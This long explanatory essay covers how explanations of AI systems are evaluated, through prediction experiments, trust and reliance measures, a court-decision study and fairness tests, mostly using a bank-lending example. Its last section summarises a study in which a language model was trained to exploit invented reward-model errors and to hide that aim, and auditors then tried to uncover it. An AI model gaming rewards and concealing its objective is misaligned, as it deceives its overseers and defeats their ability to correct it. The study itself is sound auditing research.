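According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), philosophers have reached no consensus on whether false accounts can help people understand AI. The bank doesn't need to settle that question. Its letter must be right about whatever the reader's task depends on, even if it is incomplete or inexact, and a test can check this. In the earlier example, the neural network's score stopped improving once debt fell below 0.5. The rule "Each unit of debt lowers the score by 3 points" is good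 enough for debts between 0.5 and 1. If the test also includes a question about a debt of 0.2, wrong answers will show that the rule has misled people.

The test should cover only what the bank would decide, not who is likely to repay. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation can't establish how the world works. Accuracy concerns only outcomes and faithfulness concerns only the model, so together they can suggest a hypothesis, but somebody has to test it by other means.

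### Experiments on prediction

Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the output, then predict the output after the input changes.

The scores are easy to misread. If the bank refuses 70 of the 100 applicants in a test, anyone who always answers "refuse" gets 70% right. Someone who guesses at random, answering "refuse" 70% of the time, gets about 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The experiment also needs a group without explanations, because no one can know in advance how well such people will do. If that group scores 66% and the group with explanations scores 74%, the explanations added 8 points, but the people who had them did only 4 points better than someone who always answers "refuse" without reading the applications.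 A test with 50 refusals and 50 approvals would make such a small gain easier to see, because always answering "refuse" would then score 50%.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) identified other flaws in earlier experiments. Three studies had asked people to predict the same cases that the explanations described. That can make the task trivial, since a LIME explanation includes the predicted output. If a model is usually right, people can also score well by giving the true answer, without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on new or altered cases, and balanced the cases the model got right with those it got wrong.

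The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would label a film review positive or negative. Others predicted whether it would classify a person in a census table as earning more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted its output for the new cases again.

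Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives rules that almost guarantee the same output, the prototype method shows the most similar known case, and the decision-boundary method lists edits that would reverse the output. The fourth, a composite, combines these three with LIME. The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. It groups the same answers by type of data and again by type of test.

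| | Census data | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +11.3* | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results with an asterisk were statistically significant, and even these are weak evidence. In 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance if none of the methods worked. Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests across ten combinations of method and data, about four for each, and some students left before finishing. LIME's gain of 11.3 points had a margin of error of almost 9 points either way. The prototype method also comes with its own model, so students who used it were predicting a different system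 from the one the other students saw.

The study compared each student's second score with their first, so practice could have raised the second score. It probably didn't raise it much, because several methods produced almost no gain. A separate group that studied the examples twice without explanations, like the control group in the blood-alcohol experiment, would have shown how much practice contributed.

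A 2011 study by Johan Huysmans and colleagues, which Páez describes, is more directly relevant to lending. In it, 51 graduate business students solved credit-scoring problems using models in different formats. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with decision trees or two kinds of written rule. Páez considers the study of limited use because the formats were extremely simple and all the participants were business students. Still, it suggests that the bank should try more than one layout for its letter before concluding that applicants can't understand the formula.

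Researchers now run similar tests on language models' explanations of their own answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes work by Limpijankit and colleagues, who extended counterfactual simulation to tasks in which a model writes longer text. Explanations helped more when the task depended on skill than on knowledge.

In these tests, the predictor is often another language model, as in the experiment with 18 models described earlier. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such a predictor can bypass the explanation. It might, for instance, answer the question itself and assume that the model being explained would agree. Reporting only the predictor's accuracy with explanations will then make useless explanations look good, while subtracting its accuracy without them may make good explanations look useless, because the predictor never needed them. Neither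 figure measures how much a person would learn from the explanations.

### Felt and measured understanding

Asking people whether they understood a system would be much easier than testing them, but Speith and Langer doubt that people are always able, or even willing, to answer accurately. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people explain how everyday objects work, and found that people consistently overestimated their own understanding.

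Similarly, Hase and Bansal's students rated how well each explanation revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour, but these ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test. The composite explanations were among the highest rated, but they produced no clear improvement in either set of data. Students may have liked having more information, whether or not they could use it.

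Self-reports are still useful for finding unclear wording, as with the questionnaires from Rossberg and colleagues, because people who say they don't know what a phrase means are probably right.

The bank could measure the gap between how well applicants think they understand and how well they actually do by asking them to predict how many of ten questions they will get right, then asking the questions. Suppose readers of one letter expect to get eight right and get seven, while readers of another expect nine and get five. A satisfaction survey would probably favour the second letter, although its readers learned less and were more confident. Speith and colleagues consider objective tests especially important where the explainer and the reader have conflicting interests, because the explainer may gain from giving readers a false sense of understanding. A bank that wants fewer complaints could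 gain in this way.

### What accurate predictions can hide

Accurate predictions don't always show that someone understands the model. Speith and colleagues point out that people can learn to predict a system's behavior just by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing how one leads to the other.

Suppose that in the bank's test cases, postcode risk is always the exact opposite of income, so an applicant with an income of 1 lives in an area with a risk of −1. The formula's two terms then add up to 4 × income. A participant who had never heard of the postcode rating could use the rule

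score = 4 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in job

and predict every decision correctly. Balancing refusals and approvals wouldn't expose the mistake, and neither would balancing the cases on which the model is right and wrong.

A suitable counterfactual question would reveal the difference between the participant's rule and the bank's formula. If someone with an income of 1, a debt of 0.5 and average time in their job moved to an area with a risk of 1, the participant's rule would still give 2.5, an approval, while the bank's formula would give −1.5. But the researcher has to think of separating the two inputs, and random changes to the test cases may not do so often enough to reveal the difference.

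## Testing trust as reliance on the right advice

A loan officer who can predict what the bank's scoring system will do still has to decide, for each application, whether to follow it. Researchers often describe the goal here as trust, and they usually want to increase it. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) collected many statements of this kind and named the idea behind them the explainability-trust hypothesis, which is that explainability is a suitable way to make people trust a system.

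Trust is an attitude. An officer who trusts the system expects it to help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and roughly means that trusting it would be justified.

Any of these can exist without the others. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust, as an officer might if a manager questioned every override. Kästner and colleagues give the examples of a judge who greatly trusts a racist system for assessing defendants and an elderly person who doesn't trust a navigation system despite knowing that it works reliably.

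### Why more trust is a poor goal

Kästner and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it, and suggest three reasons. People may already trust the system completely, they may not understand the explanation, or the explanation may reveal a fault. An officer who learns that the system treats a missing debt figure as zero debt should trust it less.

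Trust can also rise for no good reason. Shymanski and colleagues describe a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations in a nutrition app increased people's trust about as much as real ones did.

Explanations seem to have a modest effect even on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability would therefore account for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in trust, and a correlation can't show that the explanations caused it. Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna where residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents trusted it largely because they believed researchers had built it, not a company seeking profit, and detailed breakdowns of the calculations had little effect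 on their trust.

Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, but a high score doesn't show whether the system deserved that trust. A better goal is calibrated trust, where people trust a system when it is likely to be right and doubt it when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people both correct and incorrect advice.

### Building a system that deserves trust

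Kästner and colleagues think designers should focus on trustworthiness. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. They deliberately leave "works properly" vague, and it can include fairness even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement.

Because of the second condition, the same system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. In their example, a new cancer detection system may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist who has no insight into how it works.

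They give three reasons for putting trustworthiness first. Designers can control whether a system works and supply evidence that it does, but they have little control over users' preconceptions or what users hear from friends. A racist system in court is also likely to do more harm than a fair one, whether or not anyone trusts either. Finally, people persuaded to trust a bad system will probably stop when it fails, whereas a good system can earn trust over time.

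The argument about harm is weaker when people can ignore the system. A fair scoring model does not help applicants if every loan officer overrules it. Kästner and colleagues accept that the ideal is a trustworthy system that people also trust. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, treats building trustworthy systems and helping outsiders judge them accurately as separate objectives.

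Kästner and colleagues argue on theoretical rather than experimental grounds that explanations can help with the second condition by giving people reason to believe that a system works. A good track record can do the same, so an explanation would be most useful for an unusual applicant whom the record doesn't cover.

### When trust is warranted

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "contract" for what a person trusts a system to do, such as make correct predictions, protect privacy or not discriminate by race. They insist that researchers state the contract explicitly. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. Unlike Kästner and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't depend on what anyone would be justified in believing.

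Trust also requires risk. Someone who already knows the answer, or loses nothing if the system is wrong, isn't depending on it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore think that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate model with an attractive interface. If users trust the model because of the interface, their trust is unwarranted even though the model is good, because they would trust a less accurate model just as much.

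This leads to a test with three steps: measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system actually is, and measure their trust again. The bank could adapt it by giving two groups of officers the same screens but different systems, one right on 80 of 100 files and the other on 60. If both groups accepted 90 of the 100 recommendations, their trust would depend little on the system's quality. If explanations help calibrate trust, the difference in acceptance between the better and the worse system should be larger among officers who see explanations. The officers would need to see enough files to notice that the systems differ in quality, and to face real consequences for wrong decisions.

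Matching overall trust to overall accuracy is not enough to ensure that people rely on the right advice. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss on average but is more reliable for some groups of people. Suppose its advice is correct for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 50%, but an officer who knew the pattern could be right 90% of the time by following its advice on salaried applicants and doing the opposite for self-employed ones.

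### Counting good and bad reliance

Researchers can measure this kind of discrimination by looking at what people do with each recommendation. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. As shares, these are

over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

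Reliance is appropriate when both are low. The simplest combined measure is

appropriate reliance = (right recommendations accepted + wrong recommendations rejected) / all recommendations

When there are only two possible decisions, such as approve and refuse, this equals the share of final decisions that are correct.

In a hypothetical test, the system is right on 80 of 100 files. The same officer reviews comparable files with and without explanations.

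| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 18 |
| All recommendations accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 2.5% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

With the explanations, the officer still gets 80 decisions right, the same number as if the officer had accepted every recommendation unread. A manager who measured acceptance would nevertheless conclude that the explanations were a success. The officer now accepts six more wrong recommendations and rejects six fewer right ones, which could matter a great deal if one kind of mistake costs more than the other. The bank should therefore report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

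These figures still don't show whether the officer followed the system or would have reached the same decision anyway. To find out, researchers can ask people to decide alone first, then show them the advice and ask for a final decision. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 used a sequence like this.

Suppose the officer's decisions before seeing any advice match 66 of the system's 80 right recommendations and 6 of its 20 wrong ones. The officer and the system then disagree on 28 files, and each is right on 14. Suppose also that the officer never changes a decision that the system agrees with.

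| Files on which they disagree | Officer switches without explanations | Officer switches with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| System right (14) | 6 | 12 |
| System wrong (14) | 6 | 12 |

The explanations make the officer twice as likely to give way to the advice but no better at choosing when to do so. If the officer had always chosen correctly between their own judgment and the advice, they would have got 94 files right, all except the six on which both were wrong.

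### Can a person and an AI system outperform both?

The same behaviour can look like an improvement if the system is more accurate. Suppose the system is right on 95 of 100 files and the officer accepts the same shares of right and wrong advice as before. Correct decisions then rise from 87.5 without explanations to about 93 with them. A study that compared only these two figures would show that explanations help, but the bank would get 95 right if it removed the officer and let the system decide.

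*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem throughout the earlier research. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI system 87.0%, and people with the system's help 74.6%. Studies of predicting loan defaults, house prices and low blood oxygen showed the same pattern. Explanations had brought people closer to the system's performance, but the studies had not shown that the people contributed anything.

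Bansal and colleagues studied whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone. Such an improvement is easiest to see when the two are about equally good, so the researchers chose test questions on which the system's accuracy was close to the average person's.

The study recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each person in the review tasks saw 50 reviews, and the system was right on 84% of them. The law school task had 20 questions, and the system was right on 65%. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition.

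Some participants worked alone. Others saw the system's recommendation and its confidence (its estimated chance of being right), and the rest also saw an explanation. In the review tasks, the explanations highlighted influential words or phrases. Some explanations supported only the recommended answer, while others also supported the runner-up. An "adaptive" version included the runner-up only when the system's confidence was low. The researchers paid people for each correct answer. In the review tasks, they added bonuses for getting more than 90% right, which nobody could earn by copying the system.

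On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the system got 84%. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence got 89%, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The other two tasks also showed complementary performance, but no significant gain from explanations over confidence alone. Adaptive explanations and explanations written by an expert didn't produce a significant gain either.

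Explanations did generally make people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy therefore rose when the system was right and tended to fall when it was wrong, much as with the invented loan officer. People also liked the best explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations by an expert rated the system's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, these opinions did not reliably predict performance.

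This is a strong experiment for its purpose, because it compared people who saw explanations with people who already knew how confident the system was. Comparing them with people who saw only the recommendation would have been an easier test. But the results may not carry over to loan officers. Participants found out after each answer whether they were right, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. Also, one researcher wrote a plausible supporting argument for every answer on the law school questions, including the wrong ones. These arguments don't describe how the model reached its answers, and it isn't surprising that well-written arguments for wrong answers misled people.

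More recent research is still mixed. Raees and Papangelis classify the effects of explanations and other interventions meant to improve appropriate reliance. Seven studies showed positive effects, five showed negative effects and six showed no explicit effect. Twenty of their 22 studies used novices and seven used a simulated AI system, so little of this evidence is about professionals using a real one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people assess tutors' feedback, notes that people working with AI often fail to outperform the AI alone. However, it cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when the system was unreliable.

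### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the beer-review experiment, later proposed a simple reason for these results (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the system's answer. Describing the system's reasoning doesn't necessarily do this.

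In the bank's list of contributions, for example, "Debt lowered the score by 3" would be just as faithful to the formula if the bank had entered another customer's debt. A link to the right page of the applicant's bank statements would help an officer check the debt figure more than the list would.

Checking an AI's advice takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the proposed route much easier to check. On this account, people who follow wrong advice have often made a sensible choice not to check it, and an explanation that makes checking easier can change that choice.

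Suppose 1% of a bank's refusals are mistaken and a thorough check takes three minutes. An officer who checks every refusal then spends about 300 minutes for each mistake found. An explanation that cut the check to 30 seconds without causing the officer to miss any mistakes would reduce this to 50 minutes. An explanation that took an extra minute to read and left the officer with the same documents to search would raise it to 400. The officer's information about the formula could be equally faithful in all three cases.

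The book review results fit this account fairly well. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on that task without help. When the system was wrong, explaining its recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence, which didn't happen on the other two tasks. Bansal and colleagues suggest a slightly different reason, that people learned to rely on the system less after seeing it make obvious mistakes, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two reasons.

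The main limitation of Fok and Weld's argument is that many answers can't be verified when someone has to act on them. Unlike a proposed route through a maze, which anyone can check by tracing it, a prediction that an applicant will repay a loan over the next five years can't be checked today. A loan officer can verify the inputs and the arithmetic, and can ask whether the formula omits something important about this applicant. These checks are worth doing, but they don't test the prediction itself. To judge that, the officer would probably do better with the system's confidence and its past accuracy on similar applicants.

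Verification is also a standard for people who make decisions with AI advice, not for everyone who wants an explanation. The refused applicant, for example, has no recommendation to weigh and must decide whether to accept the refusal.

### Trust in an unfavourable court decision

UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a 2026 study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. In the study, 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable decision from a court that used AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI system worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

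The researchers measured everything on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is confidence that the process was reliable, and affective trust is emotional confidence in it.

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the system works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

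The increase in cognitive trust is large for a single explanation, but it only moved the average from clear distrust to just above the middle of the scale. People who received explanations were still more inclined to appeal than not.

Everyone in the court study lost their case, so differences in trust could not reflect who won. That matters because outcomes predicted trust in an online experiment that the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer worked on, in which 929 people judged AI decisions about allocating resources. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether they considered the system fair and trusted it.

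The imaginary setting is a bigger weakness, since people who face a real fine or lose a real custody case may care much less about how a system works. The scenario may also go further than current practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the UK's senior judiciary wants AI to support judges' decisions rather than replace them, and that current pilots include summarising and transcribing documents.

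The reported results don't show whether the imagined decision was right. If it was wrong, the explanations discouraged people from correcting it, yet a court could still present the results as a success because people trusted the process more and wanted to appeal less.

Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and 60% of the people who lose would appeal without an explanation. If explanations cut this to 45% for right and wrong decisions alike, the court avoids 135 appeals against right decisions, but 15 more wrong decisions go unchallenged. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what an appeal costs and how much the wrong decisions harm people. If an explanation helped people judge their own case, appeals against right decisions would fall, while appeals against wrong ones would stay the same or even increase.

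The explanations don't seem to have worked this way. A general account of how an AI system works doesn't show whether it made a mistake in a particular case, yet it lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as an account of how the system had reached its recommendation. This suggests that people were responding to something other than evidence about the decision in their own case.

The researchers say people were responding to procedural justice, meaning how fairly the court treats them, as distinct from whether they win. In their analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. On this view, a court owes people an explanation because the decision affects them, and someone who accepts a loss after fair treatment hasn't been fooled. Courts will always disappoint many people, and the legal system would be very slow if everyone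 who lost appealed.

Research on real defendants gives this some support. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a study of Dutch criminal cases, found that defendants who felt more fairly treated had weaker intentions to protest against the outcome. It suggests that fair treatment could reduce the number of appeals and their social costs, but notes that intending to protest is not the same as appealing. It also reports that defendants initiate more than 90% of appeals against criminal verdicts, so if explanations persuade wrongly convicted defendants not to appeal, it is unlikely that anyone else will appeal for them.

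Procedural justice is a good reason to give explanations, but it only weakly supports counting fewer appeals as a success. Respecting someone who has lost a case includes giving them a fair chance to find out that the court was wrong, and a right to contest the decision does little for them if the explanation reassures them so much that they don't use it. A court could also make people feel respected by sending a courteous letter that contained no useful information.

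To separate these possibilities, researchers could give participants a short case file and plant a clear error in half of the decisions. One group would receive no explanation, another a polite but empty one, and the others the two kinds of explanation from the Dublin study. The researchers would then count appeals against correct and mistaken decisions separately. If the empty explanation reduced appeals as much as the real ones did, the court would know that people were responding to politeness.

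## Testing whether explanations reveal unfairness and other faults

People's sense of whether a bank treated them fairly may not match whether its formula is fair. The common claim that explanations serve fairness could therefore mean several things. Explanations might lead the bank to adopt a fairer formula, which a researcher could check by comparing its decisions before and after. They might help people detect an unfair formula, in which case people with explanations should be better at telling unfair formulas from fair ones. Or they might only make applicants feel fairly treated, which a survey would be enough to test.

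*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found that their claims about fairness were often vague, lacked a stated moral basis, or went beyond what the methods could do. Explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness, though some articles treated it as one or the other. Publishing an unfair formula doesn't make it fairer, and, as Krishnan argued, an auditor can compare approval rates without an explanation.

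### Fairness criteria that can't all hold

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 50 would. In both groups, the bank approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 72 | 45 |
| Would default and get a loan | 4 | 10 |
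| Total approved | 76 | 55 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

Group criteria compare figures like these. The bank satisfies equalised odds because the chance of approval is the same in both groups for people who would repay, and also for people who would default. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, and predictive parity, which requires approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay.

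Adjusting the approvals doesn't solve the problem. When repayment rates differ, a bank that approves some good borrowers can satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity only if it never lends to anyone who would default. Even then, it would approve more people from group A and so fail demographic parity.

This conflict was central to the dispute over COMPAS, the American tool for predicting re-arrest, in which both sides' findings could be correct. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer of COMPAS had tested it for predictive parity, while journalists at ProPublica found that it failed equalised odds, to the disadvantage of Black defendants.

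Individual fairness criteria require similar people to get similar decisions, so somebody has to define "similar". Two applicants with the same finances but different postcodes are similar only if where they live shouldn't affect the decision. These criteria can also conflict with group criteria. If the bank accepted lower scores from group B to equalise approval rates, two people from different groups with the same score could get different decisions.

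Causal criteria for fairness depend on whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Judging this requires assumptions about what else would have been different, such as where the person lived. The 2023 survey cites critics who doubt that this comparison makes sense for a characteristic like sex, because some things shown as effects of sex in a causal diagram are part of the category's social meaning.

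A study that asks auditors to find unfair models therefore needs a fairness criterion to determine which answers are correct. A regulator would call the bank in the table unfair under demographic parity but not under equalised odds.

Leaving ethnicity out of the formula doesn't guarantee fairness either. The bank's formula never used ethnicity, so any faithful list of contributions would give it zero. But if postcode risk is 1 unit higher on average for minority applicants, it lowers their scores by 2 points on average. Fairness researchers call this redundant encoding, meaning that other inputs carry the omitted information.

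Using a sensitive characteristic can even make a model fairer. In the survey's example, richer students can afford coaching and retake a university entrance test, so the same score may predict different results for different groups. A model that ignores group membership will misjudge some students. An explanation that assigns ethnicity zero importance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes.

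### Eight aims along a system's life

The 2024 paper sorts fairness goals into eight aims and places each at the stage of development where it matters most. The table's last column applies the paper's suggestions to the bank.

| Aim | Stage | Information that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness understanding | Defining the problem | Repayment rates by group, to help choose a criterion |
| Data fairness | Collecting and analysing data | Who is missing from the loan records, and whose records contain errors |
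| Formal fairness | Building and evaluating the model | Approval and error rates, and the inputs behind any gap |
| Perceived fairness | Evaluation onwards | Reasons that applicants can compare with their own idea of fairness |
| Fairness with human oversight | Use | The model's uncertainty, and similar past cases |
| Empowering fairness | Use | What would change the decision, and whom to contact |
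| Long-term fairness | Use, over years | Changes in approval rates and in applicants' behaviour |
| Informational fairness | Every stage | An honest account of the choices and trade-offs above |

This is a good way to find out what someone means by "fairness". It gives weaker support for explanation methods, because Deck and colleagues use "explainable AI" for any information that improves someone's understanding of some aspect of a system. Much of the last column is ordinary statistics. A definition this broad makes it almost certain that explainable AI can help with fairness, but a bank deciding whether to buy a tool for SHAP values learns little from that. The paper illustrates its scheme with COMPAS but doesn't test the scheme.

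Counterfactual explanations can show loan applicants exactly how to reach the approval threshold. If only some applicants get this information or can act on it, the explanations themselves can create unfairness that a bank could easily miss. The bank could check for this by comparing how much refused applicants in each group would have to change to get a loan.

### A true reason that hides the postcode

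The applicant with a debt of 0.5 scores −1. Debt lowers the score by 1.5 points and postcode risk lowers it by 1, so a letter that gives only the main reason will correctly cite debt.

If this applicant lived in an area with a postcode risk of −0.5 and nothing else changed, postcode would add 1 point instead of subtracting 1, the score would rise to +1, and the bank would approve the loan. In that sense, the area decided the outcome, and so did debt, since cutting it to 1/6 would also have been enough. A ranking by size identifies the larger contribution but gives the applicant no reason to ask about the other one.

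The bank has little incentive to mention it. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by Jean-Marie John-Mathews on denunciatory power, his term for an explanation's capacity to reveal an unfair incident. The experiment showed that companies can reduce negative feedback by choosing the explanation with the least denunciatory power. A company can also design explanations to conceal a model's bias.

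Rather than rely on the letter, an auditor could run a program that makes the same change to every refused application and counts the reversals. If the change reversed 30 of 100 refusals in the minority group and 10 of 100 in the majority group, the rating would be decisive three times as often for refused minority applicants. The auditor would still need repayment records, and a view about what information lenders may use, to judge whether that difference was unjustified.

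Some unfairness doesn't appear in group statistics. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that a model can satisfy every standard fairness criterion in its outputs and still be unfair in its reasoning. For instance, the postcode penalty might lower minority applicants' scores by a point on average, while their longer average time in their jobs raised them by a point. Approval rates could then be equal, but a minority applicant who had just changed jobs would receive the penalty without the compensation. Looking inside the model could reveal this even when approval rates are equal. However, Popoola and Sheppard warn that post-hoc methods have serious drawbacks for certifying that a model's reasoning is fair.

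### Feeling fairly treated

The 2023 survey reports some experimental evidence that explanations make people feel better informed, including in studies by Jakob Schoeffer, one of the survey's authors. Findings on whether explanations make people consider the process or the outcome fairer are mostly inconclusive. One likely reason is that an explanation makes the bank seem more open but may also reveal a postcode rating that the applicant objects to.

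A rise in perceived fairness can also mean that explanations are making an unfair model seem fairer. In one experiment, explanations increased trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario had presented the model as unfair. In work by Avital Shulner-Tal and colleagues, the outcome influenced perceived fairness most, and people tended to regard unfavourable decisions as unfair whatever the explanation.

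Deck and colleagues therefore prefer appropriate perceptions, which are positive if and only if the system is fair. Testing whether explanations produce such perceptions requires at least one system that the researchers have judged unfair by a stated criterion, which the hiring experiment designed at Dagstuhl lacked. The bank could refuse every participant, using the postcode rating for half and leaving it out for the rest. Suppose the average fairness score without a letter is 3 out of 7 for both versions. If a letter raises both scores to 5, it has only reassured people. If it raises the score to 5 for the version without the postcode rating and lowers it to 2 for the other, it has helped people tell the two versions apart.

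People who correctly notice that a model uses a sensitive input may still not make fairer decisions. The survey cites Schoeffer's finding that popular feature attributions, such as LIME and SHAP, don't reliably help people make outcomes fairer across groups. The 2024 paper adds that such explanations may make people's decisions less fair. Both papers share an author with the research they cite here, so they don't independently confirm it. But the finding fits the arithmetic above, because whether a model uses a sensitive input is a poor guide to whether its outcomes are fair.

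### Planting a fault

Researchers need models with known faults to test whether explanations help people detect unfairness. They can build a model with a deliberate fault, give explanations to some people but not others, and count how many in each group find the fault.

For the bank, researchers could build 20 versions of the scoring model and add a hidden penalty for certain areas to ten of them. One group of auditors would see only each version's decisions, a second would also see feature attributions, and a third would see the decisions and approval rates by area. As in the loan-officer study, the ten versions without the penalty would show how often auditors report a fault that isn't there. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether approval rates, a simpler tool, work as well as attributions.

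The same design works for other faults. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 52.9% of the practitioners they surveyed had wanted explanations for debugging. A common target is a spurious cue, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as snow in pictures of wolves.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran influential early experiments of this kind on image models. In 2020 they reported that people trying to identify defective models relied mainly on the models' predictions rather than on the feature attributions. In 2022 they found that three types of post-hoc explanation were ineffective at revealing a spurious cue that the user didn't already know about, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model didn't use. Analysts can check an explanation for a cue they already suspect,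 such as snow, but they need the most help when they don't know what to look for.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers have applied the design to language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to investigate it.

The aim involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing all 52 and then rewarded it for exploiting 47. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new errors described in a prompt. This was good evidence that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever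 reward models were said to favour, not just 47 separate habits. Further training taught it not to disclose this tendency.

The table gives the time each team took to discover that the model had learned about the invented errors.

| Team | Access | Found it? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
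| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | Over 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. Team 1's only researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected nearly 200 active features before finding one that led to the documents about reward models.

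This result was a less clear success for explanations of a model's internals than it first appeared, because Marks and colleagues also found the documents with an ordinary search of the training data. The search used the same sentence and a small, unrelated language model to find texts with similar meanings. The autoencoder did succeed on some inputs where the search failed, such as an example of the model adding chocolate to a recipe. Marks and colleagues conclude that such tools can in principle help with audits, but that only more blind experiments could show whether they do in practice.

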